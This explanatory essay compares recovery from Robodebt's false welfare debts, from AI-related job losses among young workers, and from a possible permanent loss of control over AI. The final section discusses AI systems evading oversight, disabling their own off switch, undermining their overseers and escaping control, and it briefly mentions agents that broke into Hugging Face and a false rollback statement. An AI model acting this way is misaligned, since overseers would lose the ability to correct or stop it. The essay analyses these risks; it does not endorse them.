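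Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on a benefit of $550 a fortnight. She correctly reports that she earns nothing while on the benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the system averages this to $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The system then calculates that she was overpaid 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $450 each fortnight, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty brings the debt to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

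Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, or if her employer had stated that she worked only half the year. But people mostly claim benefits when they are earning least, so spreading a year's income evenly tends to overstate what they earned while claiming. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that students are particularly badly affected, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

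Staff seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed that their income was regular. Human Services had evidence that averaging was unreliable without such a check. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Some of the differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the debts were false.

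About 80 per cent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent the scheme's error rate. This better-known figure is more misleading because it leaves out every wrong debt among the 80 per cent, including any like the woman's.

### The burden of proof

Each recipient can be treated as a target and the letter demanding an explanation as the hit, though the Commission did not use these naval terms. Automation greatly increased susceptibility. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 letters a week.

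Vulnerability depended on what happened after the letter. In the old reviews, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. If a recipient didn't reply, the officer had to do more work, whereas under Robodebt the recipient got a debt. About 60 per cent of recipients did not respond in the 2015 pilots, so the new rule exposed roughly that share to an averaged debt before anyone had looked at a payslip. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online system, had received such a debt.

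Many of them had little chance of replying. Human Services wrote to the addresses it had on file, which were often years old, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Those who did get the letter might need payslips from five years earlier, sometimes from employers that had gone out of business, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

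Replying could also make things worse. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the employer's correct total for the year, without any warning that the system would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people who owed nothing could not easily find the mistake.

Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who had been given a chance to supply better information. The government needed some way to deal with people who ignored its letters, and some recipients had been overpaid. But failing to answer a letter is very weak evidence that someone earned more than they reported, especially if the letter went to an old address. Asking the employer would usually have been a fairer last resort, though it would have cost more.

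The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while the recipient disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. This would limit the damage from a false debt. The recipient would still face worry and paperwork but would keep the money until somebody had checked the claim.

### Five years of warnings

The Australian departments had been warned before the scheme began, whereas OpenAI's staff took nine days to understand what their agents had done to Hugging Face.

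| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal that goes to Cabinet does not mention averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists, welfare groups and a compliance officer describe wrong or unfair debts | Ministers defend the scheme, and Human Services adds a manual step |
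| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is not enough to establish a debt | Human Services does not appeal, but continues averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm reaches a similar view in draft advice | Social Services never has the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income alone cannot prove a debt | On 19 November the government stops using it as the sole basis for debts |

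The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the beginning of 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. The 99,404 people with averaged debts that January were less than a quarter of the eventual total. That total includes people from an earlier, manual version of the scheme, but most of those affected probably received their debts after the problem was public knowledge.

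Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Commission found that Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over while falsely claiming that Human Services had changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 raised no doubts about the scheme's legality, and ministers cited it for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The false claim helped delay recovery for hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the false statement about the rollback in the Replit case briefly delayed it for one customer.

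Individual recipients could sometimes get their debts corrected. When the tribunal set aside a debt, Human Services followed its directions in that case but ignored its reasoning in all others. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn about them. In 2019, a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

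Quick repair, normally a good sign, protected the scheme in this case. Recipients who could bring a case had a fairly high chance of recovery, and each correction helped the department avoid a ruling that would have applied to everyone else. Only a second court case, brought by Deanna Amato, produced a public declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions that involve significant points of law.

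Unlike a ship's crew, Human Services had reasons not to act on a damage report. It had promised most of a $1.7 billion saving, and acting would have forced its senior officials to admit that they had overseen an unlawful scheme. Once somebody noticed the problem, the chance of repair therefore depended much more on whether the department was willing to fix it than on whether it could.

The delay did not save the government money. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Shorten quoted the Commission's estimate that running, suspending and winding back the scheme had cost about $971 million, for a net loss of about $565 million.

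### What the refunds restored

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of a class action brought by recipients. The government then announced that it would refund the averaged debts that people had paid and cancel the rest. Two rounds of compensation followed, and the second is still being paid.

| Payment | Amount | Who receives it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
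| Refunds | $746 million | About 381,000 people | Announced in 2020 |
| First settlement | About $112 million | People who had paid averaged debts | 2022 |
| Second settlement, fixed payments | $1,000 or $1,750 each | Eligible people who registered | October 2026 to March 2027 |
| Second settlement, individual claims | Depends on the loss | Eligible people who registered | From mid-2028 |

According to Beach, the government had collected about $751 million, so it returned more than 99 per cent. It could do this because its records showed who had paid and how much. Most economic losses can't be undone by reversing a single ledger entry.

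The average refund was about $1,960. The first settlement added less than $300 for each person who had paid, roughly what the refund would have earned in three years at 5 per cent simple interest. It therefore compensated them for little more than the lost use of their money.

The money was almost fully recoverable by the end of 2022, but hardly recoverable at all by the next rent payment. If the woman in the example repays her false debt at $80 a fortnight, she lives on $470 a fortnight instead of $550 for just over three years. Going without that money is interim harm, which even a full refund at the end doesn't undo.

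Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* quotes the Commission's finding that people took out loans, used credit cards or depleted their superannuation (retirement savings). A refund of the debt does not cover the interest on a loan or the returns the savings would have earned.

Refunds also don't make up for the time people lost. One recipient, who was already dealing with mental health problems, told The Canberra Times that he had spent "hours on end" on the phone and that nobody would listen. The Commission found that the scheme made many people feel like criminals, and cancelling their debts years later may do little to change that.

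The Commission heard evidence that the scheme was a factor in at least three suicides, and it was confident that there had been other such tragedies, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*. It also found that by July 2017 the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, knew of two deaths in which families had identified the scheme as a factor. He did not order a comprehensive review. Nearly all the money was returned, but the deaths are permanent harm and belong in any assessment of the scheme.

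### The second settlement

The Commission's work made thousands of documents public, and some of them supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $475 million more in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. According to SBS, the Commission had thought a compensation scheme would be too complex to set up and had recommended higher welfare payments instead.

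About 125,000 people registered, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. After $35 million for the company that funded the lawsuit and some smaller deductions, about $3,500 remains per registered person. People from whom the government took money they did not owe can receive $1,750 without providing evidence. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss.

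Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. People close to someone who died can also claim if a debt materially contributed to the death and the death made them psychiatrically ill.

The settlement puts part of the burden of proof back on the recipients. One person objected that people in severe hardship had often been unable to afford medical help and so had no records to support a claim. Another pointed out that the first settlement had not required anyone to register, and that many victims were unlikely to realise they now had to. Beach approved the terms, partly because the compensation is limited and requiring some proof keeps it from going to unfounded claims.

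The fixed payments partly answer the first objection, but the second seems stronger. The court accepted registrations for ten weeks after the original deadline of 6 March 2026, but the number who registered is still less than a third of the 433,000 people against whom the government had claimed unlawful debts. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

Without an exemption, the compensation might have caused new losses by reducing recipients' benefits under the current income test. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that in September 2026 Parliament passed a bill exempting the payments. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, recipients will not pay tax on the money or have to report it as income.

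Individual claims will take the longest, but they are the only way to recover extra costs such as interest on a loan. Someone who borrowed in early 2017 to pay a false debt may wait more than eleven years to get that interest back.

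## Job losses in occupations exposed to AI

The Australian government could refund people who paid false debts because it knew who had paid and how much. Nobody has a similar record of who has lost work because of AI. Employers laid off some of these people, but others applied for jobs that companies had quietly decided not to fill, and may never learn why they weren't hired. The harm builds up over years rather than happening at a single moment. Economists have to look for it by comparing groups of workers, and in 2026 their comparisons produced different results.

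### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could do their tasks, then compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

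From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6 per cent across the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

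The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of young people out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in each group, and ten who would have taken exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead. The groups then have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18 per cent, although everybody has a job. This kind of shift may explain part of the real gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. But employment grew in every older age group, so young people did fall behind, and the headcounts don't show what happened to those who weren't hired.

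Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring. Separations, which include resignations and layoffs, became less common among young workers, and they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

It is harder to tell how many of these job losses AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by adjusting for further differences between occupations, using data from firms with records going back to 2018. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

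| Adjusted for | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after they had peaked, but adjusting for education halves the estimate. With all three adjustments, the result is statistically compatible with no gap. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be making graduate jobs harder to get, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The exposed occupations were also on a somewhat different path before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject as flawed the diagnosis that AI is displacing young workers.

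The best evidence for AI's involvement is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have the chatbot Claude do tasks for them, but showed no such pattern where people mostly use it for assistance. Interest rates and remote work do not easily explain that difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still present their results as early descriptive signs, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

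### Why results from other countries differ

In France, employers have reduced permanent hiring of young people more sharply in the occupations where generative AI can most easily do or help with the work. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report this in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France. They also report that fewer contracts are ending, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. These findings are compatible. If a firm with 100 staff used to hire ten people and lose ten each year, and now hired six and lost six, it would still have 100 staff but would hire four fewer people a year.

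Statistics Canada's results look more reassuring. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) analysed a monthly household survey up to December 2025. Employment had grown by about 5 per cent since November 2022 among people aged 15 to 29, half as much as among those aged 30 to 49, but growth in the younger group did not differ significantly between exposed and other jobs. A later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

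Mehdi and Frenette's wider age group may explain part of the disagreement with the American figures. If 22- to 25-year-olds made up a third of young employees, and only they were affected, a 19 per cent gap among them would shrink to about 6 per cent across the whole group, which a household survey could easily miss. Mehdi and Frenette's most exposed category is also broad, with shop assistants as well as software engineers. In coding jobs alone, their results are closer to the American ones, since employment grew among people aged 30 to 49 and stagnated among those under 30. The ADP data may overstate the gap, because they over-represent large firms and exposed occupations and show a bigger gap than US national surveys do.

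Norway is harder to explain this way. In 2025, 35 per cent of its workers used generative AI on the job, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. But *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers using three methods found no evidence that young workers are particularly vulnerable. In Sweden, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026) compares workers at the same employer and reports a relative fall of 6.5 per cent in employment for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs. It links the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to the weaker economy.

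The studies give fairly good evidence that young people in several countries are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations. They give much less evidence about AI's total effect on employment, because comparing occupations misses anything that raises or lowers employment in all of them, such as extra demand from higher productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect, partly because firms' adoption is still modest. A Banque de France survey by Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, and that these firms expect it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

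### Exposure, savings and the next job

The most natural target for the naval measures is a person who works, or hopes to work, in an exposed occupation. Losing a job can count as the hit for an employee, while the nearest equivalent for someone looking for a first job is a gradual fall in the chance of getting one.

Exposure scores alone are a poor guide to susceptibility, because they measure what AI could do, and employers may not use it that way. Mehdi and Frenette report that 12 per cent of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in 2024–25, and that about 6 per cent of those had cut jobs because of it. The businesses that cut jobs were therefore less than 1 per cent of all businesses, although this figure leaves out jobs lost at competitors of the businesses using AI.

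Vulnerability depends on what a person can live on without the wage, such as savings, unemployment insurance or a partner's income. In Canada, exposed jobs tend to be better paid and more often come with a pension plan, so the people in them have more to lose but probably also more to fall back on. Manning and Aguirre (2026), cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, estimate that most highly exposed American workers are relatively well placed to adapt to losing a job to AI, but that about 6.1 million are not, because of their age, low savings, narrow skills or a lack of other jobs nearby. Most of these 6.1 million are women in clerical and administrative work.

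Bank of Canada economists provide rare evidence on recoverability by comparing how likely unemployed people from more and less exposed occupations are to find work. In 2015–19, the estimated chance of finding a job was 2.2 percentage points lower for someone from a fully exposed occupation than for someone from an occupation with no exposure. By 2025 the difference was 13.9 points. No real occupation is at either extreme. For two occupations 0.3 apart on the 0-to-1 exposure scale, the 2025 difference would be about four points.

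Suppose people from the less exposed occupation have a 25 per cent chance of finding work each month, and people from the more exposed one have a 21 per cent chance. After six months, 82 per cent of the first group and 76 per cent of the second would have found a job. Exposed workers had become slower to recover, but the rate at which people lost or left jobs had hardly changed. The pandemic, immigration and trade disputes also affected the labour market in these years, and the Bank's economists do not attribute the change to AI alone.

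### What losing a job costs

A new job is often only a partial recovery. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, 1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left firms that were shedding staff. Five years or more after leaving, they were still earning about 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise. Davis and von Wachter (*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, 2011) used US social security records to estimate how much men lost in earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff. Discounted to the date of the layoff, the losses came to 1.4 years of previous earnings if unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

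For a man who had earned $50,000, the smaller loss is $70,000. American unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of earnings for up to 26 weeks, which would give him at most $12,500. The benefits run out just as the larger part of the loss begins, when he is working again at lower pay.

Some of the harm is permanent. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that death rates among long-serving men were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after displacement, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher 20 years later. Workers in poor health may be more likely to lose their jobs, but this is a less convincing explanation for the higher death rates when a firm lays off much of its staff at once.

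Most of these workers had spent years with one employer, and many were in manufacturing. The workers who seem to be losing out in the AI studies are at the start of their careers and have little experience for a layoff to devalue. Research on graduates who enter the job market in a recession is a closer match. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 per cent less. The loss halved within five years and faded within ten, largely because the graduates moved to better employers.

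That would be fairly high recoverability over ten years, but recessions are temporary. If companies permanently need fewer junior staff, later graduates will face the same shortage of jobs, and there may not be as many better employers to move to.

If AI begins to displace experienced workers on a large scale, the older research will become more relevant, and it may be too optimistic. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Displaced workers often lack the skills that new jobs in their old occupation require, so they move to an occupation that uses the skills they have but pays less.

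### Regions hit by Chinese imports

When jobs disappear from one area, people's chances of recovery also depend on how many of their neighbours are looking for work at the same time. The best-studied example is the growth in US imports from China, which closed factories in many smaller towns in the 2000s. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared areas that were more and less exposed to competition from these imports. The shock levelled off around 2010, but employment rates and income per head in the harder-hit areas were still depressed in 2019. Few people moved away. For every 100 manufacturing jobs lost, the number of people in work fell by about 86, so other industries absorbed only a small part of the loss.

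*Places versus People* (2025), a later study by the same economists and colleagues, followed individual workers. It found that the number of jobs in the affected areas more than recovered after 2010, mostly through growth in services such as health care, education and retail, but the people who took these jobs were largely young adults and immigrants in their first American jobs. Few former factory workers moved into the growing industries, and workers who had been there at the start did not fully recover their earnings. Job counts alone would therefore overstate how well the original workers recovered.

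AI-exposed work is mainly office work, much of it in large cities with many kinds of employer. Autor and colleagues found that Chinese import competition had the worst effects in areas with few graduates and a narrow range of industries, which suggests that most places exposed to AI should cope better, though a town that depends on a call centre might not. The AI shock may also last longer. Chinese import competition stopped intensifying after about a decade, whereas AI systems are still improving, and an office worker who retrains may find that AI has reached the new occupation too.

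### Adaptation instead of restoration

"Return to the earlier state" is a poor test of recovery for workers, though it suits a damaged ship or a depleted bank balance. It is too strict when an occupation disappears, because a clerk who lost her job that way would never count as recovered, even if she now had a better one. The test can also be too lenient. A 22-year-old who had no job before the slowdown and has none now would count as recovered.

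Restoring the old jobs could also cost more than it was worth. Suppose an insurer replaces ten clerks, each earning $50,000, with software that costs $200,000 a year, and the clerks find other work at 25 per cent less. The insurer or its customers gain $300,000 a year, while the clerks together lose $125,000. Rehiring the clerks would give up that gain, which is more than enough to compensate them. But the insurer is not obliged to compensate them, and the clerks benefit from the increase in total income only if some of it reaches them.

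A better test is whether a person has, by a stated date, the income and security they would probably have had without the job loss. This measures adaptation, because the person can reach that level in a different way than before. The displacement studies already apply a similar test by comparing laid-off workers with comparable people who kept their jobs. By this test, the average Canadian who graduates in a recession recovers within ten years, but many American men who lose their jobs in mass layoffs don't recover within 20. Losses in the meantime still count as interim harm, even for people who later recover.

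AI makes it harder to choose a comparison group. If it lowers pay for all clerks, a dismissed clerk could catch up with those who kept their jobs only because their pay fell. Researchers would also need to compare her with workers in less exposed occupations. A test of a region's recovery should follow the people who lived there at the start, including those who left.

### Retraining and wage insurance

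DG Trésor calls for public support to help affected workers change occupation. Retraining is the usual proposal, and its record is mixed. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a large randomised trial of the main US programme for adults and displaced workers, in which offering money for training did not raise earnings within 30 months. Many in the comparison group found training elsewhere, so the result is better evidence about this particular funding than about whether training works.

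Studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme that offered training and income support to workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, reached opposite conclusions. Schochet and colleagues (2012) matched participants with similar unemployment claimants and found that participants were earning less four years later. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, instead used differences in leniency among the officials who decided on applications, and found that workers whose groups were approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman's method is more convincing, because people who sign up for retraining may have worse prospects in ways that matching can't detect. But the annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year, perhaps because the new skills had also lost value.

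The benefit of retraining depends on the subject. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) found that a year of community college raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. Most of this gain came from technical, maths and science courses, and other courses added little or nothing. Katz and colleagues (2022) report in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* that programmes training people for particular industries with good jobs raised earnings by 12 to 34 per cent. Those programmes screen their applicants and mostly serve low-wage workers, so a laid-off accountant might not benefit as much.

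Wage insurance addresses the loss that remains after a person finds work. Under the American version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned about a quarter more over four years, and the programme probably paid for itself through extra taxes and lower benefits.

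An earlier Canadian experiment, reported in *Testing a Re-employment Incentive for Displaced Workers* (Bloom and colleagues, 1999), was less encouraging. It offered randomly chosen workers 75 per cent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. The payments helped those who received them, but the offer did little to speed up the search, raising the share who found full-time work in time by only about four percentage points.

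The American wage insurance scheme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, and it never covered people who lost their jobs to software. Extending it to cover a 55-year-old clerk who loses her job this way would be fairly simple, but it wouldn't help a graduate who can't find a first job, because she has no earlier wage to insure.

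## Loss of control over AI with no way back

A worker who loses a job to AI may eventually earn as much in another occupation, even if it takes ten years. AI researchers also discuss a harm that nobody could recover from, in which people permanently lose control of advanced AI systems. This has never happened, so the evidence consists of laboratory tests, smaller incidents and comparisons with other dangerous projects.

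### What counts as loss of control

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, with technical advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". It focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. Loss of control can also be passive, when people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them.

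Active loss of control would require AI systems that can evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures. The systems would also need a tendency to use these abilities against people's wishes, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

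Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement soon became outdated, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July kept up their intrusion for days and got round a repair. But the two companies stopped them, at a cost far below the level in the definition of loss of control.

The naval measures are awkward to apply to this definition because it already includes the result of any attempt at recovery. If an AI system escapes its operators on Monday and they easily shut it down on Tuesday, the episode doesn't count as loss of control. It is clearer to treat humanity as the target and the hit as the moment a system begins to operate outside anyone's control, whether or not people could still stop it. Susceptibility is the chance of such an escape. Vulnerability is the chance that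 the system then does damage that would be permanent unless people regained control, and recoverability is the chance that they regain it in time.

On this reading, restricting what an AI system can reach is a form of damage limitation. Bengio and colleagues note that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

### When the chance of recovery is zero

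If people cannot regain control, P(recovery) is zero and the last factor in the naval formula is 1:

P(survive) = 1 − P(hit) × P(damage given hit) × (1 − 0) = 1 − P(hit) × P(damage given hit)

This is the shorter formula that some naval designers use. Suppose the chance of a hit is 0.02 and the chance of damage given a hit is 0.5. With no chance of recovery, the chance of permanent loss is 0.01, and halving either factor halves it. Spending money on recovery reduces this chance only if it raises P(recovery) above zero. Raising P(recovery) to 0.1, for example, lowers the chance of permanent loss to 0.009, the same improvement as making a hit 10% less likely.

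The formula therefore justifies ignoring recovery only if recovery is impossible and no preparation could change that. The main disagreement is about whether preparation could make recovery possible.

### The argument for prevention first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes "endurable" from "terminal" risks. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, whereas a terminal one destroys or irreversibly cripples its victims. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

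Bostrom argues that humanity learned to manage wars, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these disasters happened many times and left survivors. An existential disaster would leave nobody able to apply the lesson. He calls it "unworkable" to handle such risks in the usual way, by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before ever experiencing it.

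Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a similar argument about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In his Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that people could not learn from a failed first attempt because it would kill them. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case at length. The discussion under *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a gap between "Before", when people can observe failures and learn from them, and "After", when a failure kills the observers. Safety methods developed Before have to work After, even if AI improves gradually between the two.

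If each attempt at a difficult project has an independent 0.5 chance of success, five attempts raise the chance of succeeding at least once to 0.97. Engineers usually improve between attempts, which raises that chance further.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that earlier attempts to align weaker AI systems, that is, to make them pursue the goals their developers intend, may not help with dangerous ones. MIRI's researchers expect many alignment problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively.

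*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) answers the objection that developers could correct a superintelligent system after switching it on. Its main example is Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Engineers had built the probe to receive software updates by radio so that they could fix problems from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the probe could no longer receive a correction. An AI system that disabled its own off switch would likewise leave its developers unable to correct it.

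The loss of Viking 1 shows that a recovery mechanism, in this case the radio link, can fail together with the thing it is meant to repair. But the lander had worked on Mars for six years by then, and its loss doesn't mean the radio link was useless.

### How much people can learn beforehand

The discussion under Yudkowsky's post quotes several researchers who had objected to earlier versions of his argument. Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error before any critical attempt. Sam Marks points out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith argues that people still learn from failures that fall short of disaster, for example by catching an AI system trying to take over.

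Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied any of this. They say he is asking whether people will learn enough, and that the critics have shown only that people will learn something. This seems to be a fair description of the disagreement, but as one participant observes, nothing in the post settles how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones.

Having only one attempt also doesn't mean the odds are poor. Yudkowsky cites France's defeat in 1940, when France had no second chance after Germany attacked through a gap in its border defences. Another commenter points out that Germany also had only one attempt and succeeded. Having a single attempt makes failure more serious, but MIRI's very high estimate depends on further claims, such as that a superintelligent system would probably have the wrong goals and that people couldn't stop it.

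### Turning an impossible recovery into a costly one

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, challenges the claim that people couldn't stop a loss of control over AI. He starts from Bengio and colleagues' definition but separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Governments need plans for regaining control in the first kind of case. In the second, a plan for afterwards is useless, but people may be able to change the conditions that make regaining control impossible.

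He calls this *resilience to impossible scenarios* and contrasts it with *resilience to containment measures*, which means making society better able to cope with an emergency shutdown. Resilience in general is the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, so it covers more than recoverability.

One example of resilience to impossible scenarios is a physical shutdown control at every large power plant, which people operate by hand and which can't be bypassed through a computer network. Gruetzemacher argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that also apply to it. The system would then have to use less certain methods, such as persuading someone to help it, which might fail or expose it.

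People would have to find nearly every route by which AI could gain permanent control. Suppose each route has an independent 0.95 chance of being secure. With ten routes, the chance that all are secure is 0.95^10, or about 0.6, and with 50 it is about 0.08. MIRI's researchers think people could anticipate a hundred methods of attack and still have barely started. Gruetzemacher accepts that the list of safeguards would need many experts and continual revision, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

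MIRI's objection is strong if the aim is a guarantee. But closing most of the routes could still help, because people would have more time to notice a system left with only slow or conspicuous ones. How much it would help depends on the system's abilities, since a superintelligent system is more likely than a moderately capable one to find a route that no expert had listed.

Gruetzemacher's proposal also overlaps with Bostrom's position. People would have to install these controls before any emergency, which takes the foresight that Bostrom calls for. Much of the work is damage limitation in naval terms, since it restricts what an escaped system could do. MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI development, meaning the monitoring, legal authority and plans needed to halt it. MIRI wants the switch used before anyone builds a superintelligent system, but adds that it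 could also help with more limited AI mishaps. Both sides therefore want some ability to shut AI down, although Gruetzemacher presents resilience as politically easier than slowing AI development, and MIRI considers a halt essential.

### A shutdown that society can bear

An emergency shutdown works only if somebody orders it in time. Gruetzemacher groups emergency measures by scale, from isolating a system within one facility to widespread shutdowns of essential infrastructure. He expects the most drastic measures to harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Leaders who knew this might wait too long to order them.

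Suppose that an uncontrolled AI system would do 1,000 units of harm and a shutdown would do 100. The shutdown is worth ordering if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of preventing the larger harm. If stored food, backup power and secure supplies of medicine reduce the shutdown's harm to 20 units, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, so leaders could act on weaker evidence.

This part of the argument is plausible, although Gruetzemacher supports it with reasoning about incentives, not evidence of how leaders have behaved. Sceptics about recovery see the same obstacle. MIRI expects shutdown to become more expensive as the economy comes to depend on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to switch off an AI system but have no acceptable way to manage without it. They recommend independent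 fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for the changeover.

A lower threshold would also lead leaders to order more shutdowns on evidence that turned out to be wrong. Gruetzemacher largely avoids this problem for the most drastic measures by requiring very strong evidence and the highest level of political approval. But he acknowledges that such evidence may not arrive quickly, so these requirements could bring back the delay that better preparation was meant to remove.

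The two forms of resilience reinforce each other. The table shows how, using invented figures for 100 imagined escapes that would each end in permanent loss if nobody intervened.

| Preparation | Escapes people could still reverse | Chance of ordering a shutdown in time | Chance that it works | Recoveries |
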